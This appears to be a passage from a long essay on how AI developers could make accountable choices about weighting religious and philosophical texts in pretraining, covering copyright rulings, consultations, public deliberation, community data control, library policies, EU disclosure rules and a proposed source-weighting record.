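Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. It is about AI and runs to about 40,000 words. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that he wants AI "disarmed", which means freeing it from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He also argues that nobody should impose the power of algorithms from above, opaquely and unilaterally.

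Applied to pretraining, this principle is an objection to how companies now choose their sources. A company that secretly tripled the weight of Augustine and Aquinas would be imposing its choice from above, which is what the pope criticises, even though the Church might like the result. The principle does not determine how much weight any text deserves, and it binds developers only if they accept it. Anthropic has consulted religious thinkers, but the spring 2026 meetings were about Claude's constitution, not how much of each source goes into its pretraining data.

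### Lawsuits and licences over books

Publishers and authors can block or charge for the use of the modern translations and commentaries that a canon needs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the most important American ruling so far for such a project, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which he also allowed. He did not excuse the library of more than seven million pirated copies it had also built. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past claims and does not license future training.

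Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. That reasoning may suit publishers of commentary especially well, because a student who can ask a chatbot to explain Ecclesiastes verse by verse has less reason to buy a commentary. Neither ruling binds other judges, so developers can't yet be sure which view courts will adopt.

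The difference affects how much a canon costs. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer who wants D. C. Lau's translation of the *Tao Te Ching* can buy the paperback and scan it. Five hundred such editions at $40 each would cost $20,000, plus scanning. A developer who needs licences would pay much more. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal with an AI company at $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, 500 titles would cost $2.5 million for each three-year term. A large laboratory could afford either option, but a university or a religious charity might only be able to afford to buy and scan the books.

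Licensing also favours publishers with large catalogues, because one contract can cover thousands of books. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Routledge, gave Microsoft access to academic content in 2024 for an initial $10 million. Routledge has a long list in philosophy and religious studies, most of it in English, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. AI developers are unlikely to seek a contract with a seminary press in Kerala that has forty titles, so the press's books may never enter a corpus even if they are legally easy to license.

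Copyright law in Europe may also limit how many times developers can train a model on the same text. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of German songs. If other courts follow the ruling, repeating a modern translation until the model can recite it would carry more legal risk than using it once.

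## Procedures for making the choice accountable

A developer who wants others to accept its choice of sources can draw on several procedures instead of leaving the choice to a few employees. These procedures can be compared by whether the people deciding know the works, whether the people affected have a part in the decision, and whether someone who disagrees can get it changed.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they decide | Record left | How to contest it |
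|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People the company invites | Nothing; they advise | Whatever the company publishes | Public criticism |
| Public deliberation | A sample of the public | Principles or priorities | Votes and recommendations | Usually only a new exercise |
| Community control | The community the texts come from | Whether and how others may use them | A licence or agreement | Refusing access |
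| Library practice | Trained staff under a written policy | Individual works | The policy and written decisions | A formal request, then an appeal |
| Disclosure | The developer and a regulator | Nothing about sources | A public summary | A complaint to the regulator |
| Several models | Each developer, and users who choose between them | A separate canon for each model | Each model's declared canon | Using another model |

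### Consultation with religious and philosophical thinkers

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described the company's meetings with religious and philosophical thinkers. Anthropic hoped these meetings would inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to hold and the behaviours it tests. The account did not list the groups Anthropic had met or mention pretraining shares. A company could consult people about a canon in the same way, but none appears to have done so.

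At least one session led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. The company does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use it.

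People who attended have mostly praised the meetings. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, spent a day and a half at Anthropic with fourteen other Christian scholars. In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, he calls the staff humble and genuinely interactive. Jenna Nicholas, a Bahá'í investor, writes in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* that she could think of little else for weeks. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that the effort was sincere and not "ethics washing". All three accepted the company's invitation, so they may view it more favourably than people it did not invite.

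Cootsona also describes a disagreement that a developer choosing a canon would face. He heard about another discussion, about users in despair, in which a Catholic suggested that Claude remind them they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist answered that the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. A developer can include both traditions' books in a corpus without resolving the disagreement, but it still has to decide how to divide the tokens between them, and it can't work that out from each side's advice.

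The meetings left little for outsiders to check. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), first published by The New York Times, draws on Elizabeth Dias's interviews with 20 thinkers involved in the effort. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company kept key parts of many conversations confidential. Green told Scientific American that his meeting left open what anyone would do with the information. In the same article, Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggested that it may make more sense to judge companies by what they do and the incentives they face than by whether they mean what they say. She also worries that religious language around AI gives leaders more power to inspire obedience.

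In an essay, the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, objects that Anthropic has planned Claude's character in detail but has no comparable plan for how Claude affects its users' character. When the essay's writer asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, he said the company had not measured this. The essay also argues that when traditions conflict, the model reconciles them before the user sees anything. Source weighting influences answers even earlier and less visibly, since a widow who asks how to mourn cannot tell whose books shaped the answer.

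Consultation can bring in people who know the works well, but the company decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice. It could partly address this with little effort by publishing which groups it consulted, what it asked them, what they advised and how it responded.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers favoured rules that had support in every group. Leaving out a small correction for low numbers of votes, the score for a rule is

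score = Π (share of group *g* that agrees)

where the product runs over the groups. With two groups, a rule that 60% of each supports scores 0.36. A rule with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores only 0.27, although its average support is the same.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on mathematics and language. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, but the company chose which part of the public's input to use.

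Later exercises also covered model behaviour. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University gathered about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, gave them briefing material and access to experts, and surveyed them before and after their discussions. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of over 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and said it had deferred or rejected others.

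A reading list would be much harder to put to a vote than a rule that a chatbot should be honest, which anyone can judge. Few people have read the Mishnah, for example, so votes on a reading list would mostly measure fame, and famous works already have the most copies on the web. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would also include only about 20 Jews, about 10 each of Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, and probably no Jains. The scoring rule multiplies the two groups' support, so a Jain commentary that 95% of one group supports, but only 10% of the other has heard of and supports, would score 0.095. A book of proverbs that 60% of both groups like would score 0.36. Approval votes also wouldn't set the weights, because voters could approve all 500 works without saying which should get more training passes.

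The public is better placed to decide what the canon is for. Sixty people chosen by lot could hear from scholars of rival schools and then decide whether the tokens should go to small traditions that the model describes badly or to works that most users would recognise, while scholars would choose the titles. An experiment by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) suggests a way to find people with relevant experience without appointing them in advance. They asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow in hard cases, and which of two values was wiser. On a question about abortion, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest.

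None of these exercises was binding on the company that ran it. A developer could at least promise beforehand to publish its reasons for every recommendation it rejects.

### Community control

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be easy to find and reuse. The alliance wrote them because easy reuse can harm a community that has no say in it. Authority to control is the most demanding of the four for pretraining because it means a community can refuse, and web crawling rarely allows for that.

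Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how such control works. In 2018 its supporters recorded more than 300 hours of Māori sentences in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It kept the data and turned down companies that wanted it. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people who gave them and allows uses that benefit Māori.

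This kind of control covers only what the community holds. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on almost 1,400 hours of web audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected, but their licence did not apply to audio that others had put online.

Communities usually know their own texts better than any developer, so this procedure does well on competence. Representation is harder to achieve. A broadcaster with local roots can speak for the people who gave it recordings, but nobody can license the Quran on behalf of all Muslims, and a council that claims to speak for a religion may leave out its rival schools. The control communities gain is also mainly the power to withhold their texts. A community that wants its texts to have more weight has to bargain, perhaps by offering corrected texts and test questions in return for a guaranteed number of training passes and access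 to the results.

Developers have to get a community's consent before training, because they cannot cleanly remove a text from a model already trained on it. A licence that covers a single training run lets the community reconsider before the next one.

### Written policies in libraries and archives

Jo and Gebru argue in *Lessons from Archives* (2020) that people who collect data for machine learning tend to take whatever is easily available, whereas archivists start from a mission statement and a collection policy. Trained staff then judge material against the policy and answer to a professional code. Jo and Gebru also recommend community archives, in which people collect and describe their own records. They acknowledge that archives have often excluded marginalised groups, and that such careful work is difficult at the scale of machine learning. Scale is much less of a problem for a canon,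 because a team could examine 500 works even though no staff could read trillions of words of web text.

The developer has to write the selection policy before anyone proposes titles. Suppose the policy admits works that a tradition's members use to settle questions of practice, and the developer includes the Talmud. A rabbi can then point out that the *Shulchan Aruch* meets the same criterion more directly. Without a written criterion, the rabbi could only say that the list seems wrong.

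Libraries also have procedures for complaints. In a typical American public library, a reader who objects to a book fills in a form. A committee reads the whole book, compares it with the selection policy and replies in writing. The reader can appeal the decision to the library's board. The book normally stays on the shelf in the meantime.

These procedures can fail when the people in charge ignore them. In 1976 the school board of Island Trees, New York, removed nine books from its libraries, although a committee it had appointed recommended keeping several of them. The dispute went to the Supreme Court. Organised campaigns are another risk. The American Library Association attributed 72% of the attempts to remove or restrict books in 2024 to pressure groups and officials. A developer should expect similar campaigns for and against particular scriptures, and should decide each request on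 its argument, not on the number of request forms submitted.

A developer's form would need to cover more than removal, since most requests would probably be to add a work, replace an edition or change how many times the model trains on a work. The remedy would also take longer than reshelving a library book, which can be done in a day, because a pretraining weight can change only in the next run. Until then, the developer could let the assistant search the missing text, or add that text in midtraining.

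Of these procedures, library practice gives people who disagree the clearest route to a decision. Its weak point is representation, which depends entirely on whom the developer hires to apply the policy.

### The European template

Since August 2025, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, so the summaries do not reveal how sources were weighted. Developers report only the total size of each kind of data, such as text or images, in one of three broad ranges. The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets.

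*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such summaries to nutrition facts on food. Food makers must at least list ingredients in order of weight, but developers do not have to do the same for their sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting ranges instead of precise figures.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks based on the template for public summaries. Apertus's summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the best of the first five assessed. Because the checks follow the template, a developer could score as well without publishing any of the weights it gave its sources. Apertus's developers published theirs elsewhere.

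The most useful part of the template for a religious community is the list of websites. Large developers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. If a developer scraped ten million domains, the list would have a million names, and large sites such as SuttaCentral might well be among them. A publisher could then check whether the developer had used its site, though not how often the model trained on it. But AIAL found that developers were leaving the list out. For sites below the cut-off, the European Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer questions from copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest. A believer who merely thinks that a model neglects her tradition may not qualify.

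The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

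Companies probably published more summaries because enforcement was approaching. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find a summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. AIAL has since found 80 summaries, including at least one from each of these six companies, though it still lists 46 models without one. But a complaint that a company gave Augustine too much weight would fail, because the office checks whether the summary is complete and does not examine individual works.

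*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because it would not tell people why the contents are there or how to contest them. Developers improvise as they build datasets but later describe the process as an orderly sequence, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently. A useful record would therefore include the options developers rejected.

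### Several models with different canons

Different organisations could each train a model on their own canon and declare what that canon contains, instead of agreeing on a single one. A Catholic university, a Buddhist foundation and a secular publisher would each choose texts they know well. Users would know which outlook they were getting, and could see disagreements that a single model might hide. For example, someone in despair could compare the Catholic and Buddhist models' answers and notice that they conflict about the soul.

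The compute required need not be prohibitive if the organisations share a pretrained model. Olmo 3's pretraining run was 59 times as long as its midtraining, so 59 organisations could each midtrain the same model differently, using about as much compute in total as one pretraining run. But all 59 models would inherit the defaults of the original mixture, which is a serious limitation for a community that objects to them.

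Separate models also move the dispute inside each tradition. Whoever builds the Muslim model has to decide how much weight to give each school of law and whether to include Shia collections of hadith. The declared canon may suit the tradition's leaders better than its dissenters. A gay teenager whose parents allow only their church's model would have less access to other views than one who uses a general assistant. People unsure what they believe need a model that covers several traditions well. Small communities may not have the money to build a model at all.

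Another objection comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that when a service gets worse, the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so the service loses the complaints that could have improved it. If observant Jews move to a Jewish model, the general assistant loses the users most likely to notice its mistakes about Judaism, and everyone else keeps reading those mistakes. Specialised models are a good addition, but developers of general assistants should still account for their own mixtures.

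### A one-page source-weighting record

These procedures work best in combination. A panel of the public can decide the purpose, staff and scholars can choose works under a written policy, and communities can control the texts they hold. The combination still lacks a document that ties the result to actual weights. A draft follows, with invented entries for a canon of 500 works and 500 million tokens.

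| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Training run | Model name and dates; 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining |
| Purpose | More accurate answers about small traditions; no claim that the texts improve conduct |
| Criterion | Works that members use for teaching or to settle practice, with commentary from rival schools where it exists |
| Traditions | Twelve, fixed before anyone proposed titles; Sunni and Shia Islam count separately |
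| Weights | Four passes in pretraining (0.03% of tokens) and two in midtraining (1%); an attached file gives the edition, translator and passes for each work, including works considered and given zero |
| Space taken from | Web pages about shopping; the share of ordinary pages on religion is unchanged |
| Permissions | 410 works out of copyright, 80 under licence, 10 by agreement with a community; two others omitted at their publishers' request |
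| People | Names of the staff who decided and the scholars who advised, with fees, affiliations and dissents |
| Rejected options | Weights by number of adherents, which left too little for Jain texts; twenty passes, which did not improve prediction of unseen commentary |
| Results | In test models with and without the canon, knowledge rose for nine traditions, did not change for two and fell for one |
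| Challenges | Open to anyone; written answer in 60 days; appeal to an outside panel; all decisions public |
| Expiry | Two years, or the next pretraining run if sooner |

The template under European rules already has optional fields for further information, where developers could put this record. Companies may reply that their mixtures are trade secrets, but that argument is stronger for the shares of code and mathematics, which affect the test scores they compete on, than for a canon that makes up 0.03% of pretraining. A developer could publish this record and keep the rest of the mixture private.

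Outsiders would also need assurance that the record is true. Before training, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the attached file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would stop the developer from quietly rewriting the list later, but would not prove that the training run followed it. An independent auditor would have to check that by comparing the file with the training logs under a confidentiality agreement. Users could run a rougher check themselves. If the record lists many passes over an obscure commentary and the model cannot recognise a page of it, something has probably gone wrong.

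The outside panel needs some power over the company. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent. Meta has committed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts but may decline its policy recommendations. A panel on sources could have the same division of powers. If a Jain scholar showed that the developer had used a faulty edition, the panel could order a correction in the next training run. If the scholar argued that Jain texts deserved twice as many passes, the panel could only recommend the change, and the company, if it refused, would have to publish its reasons.
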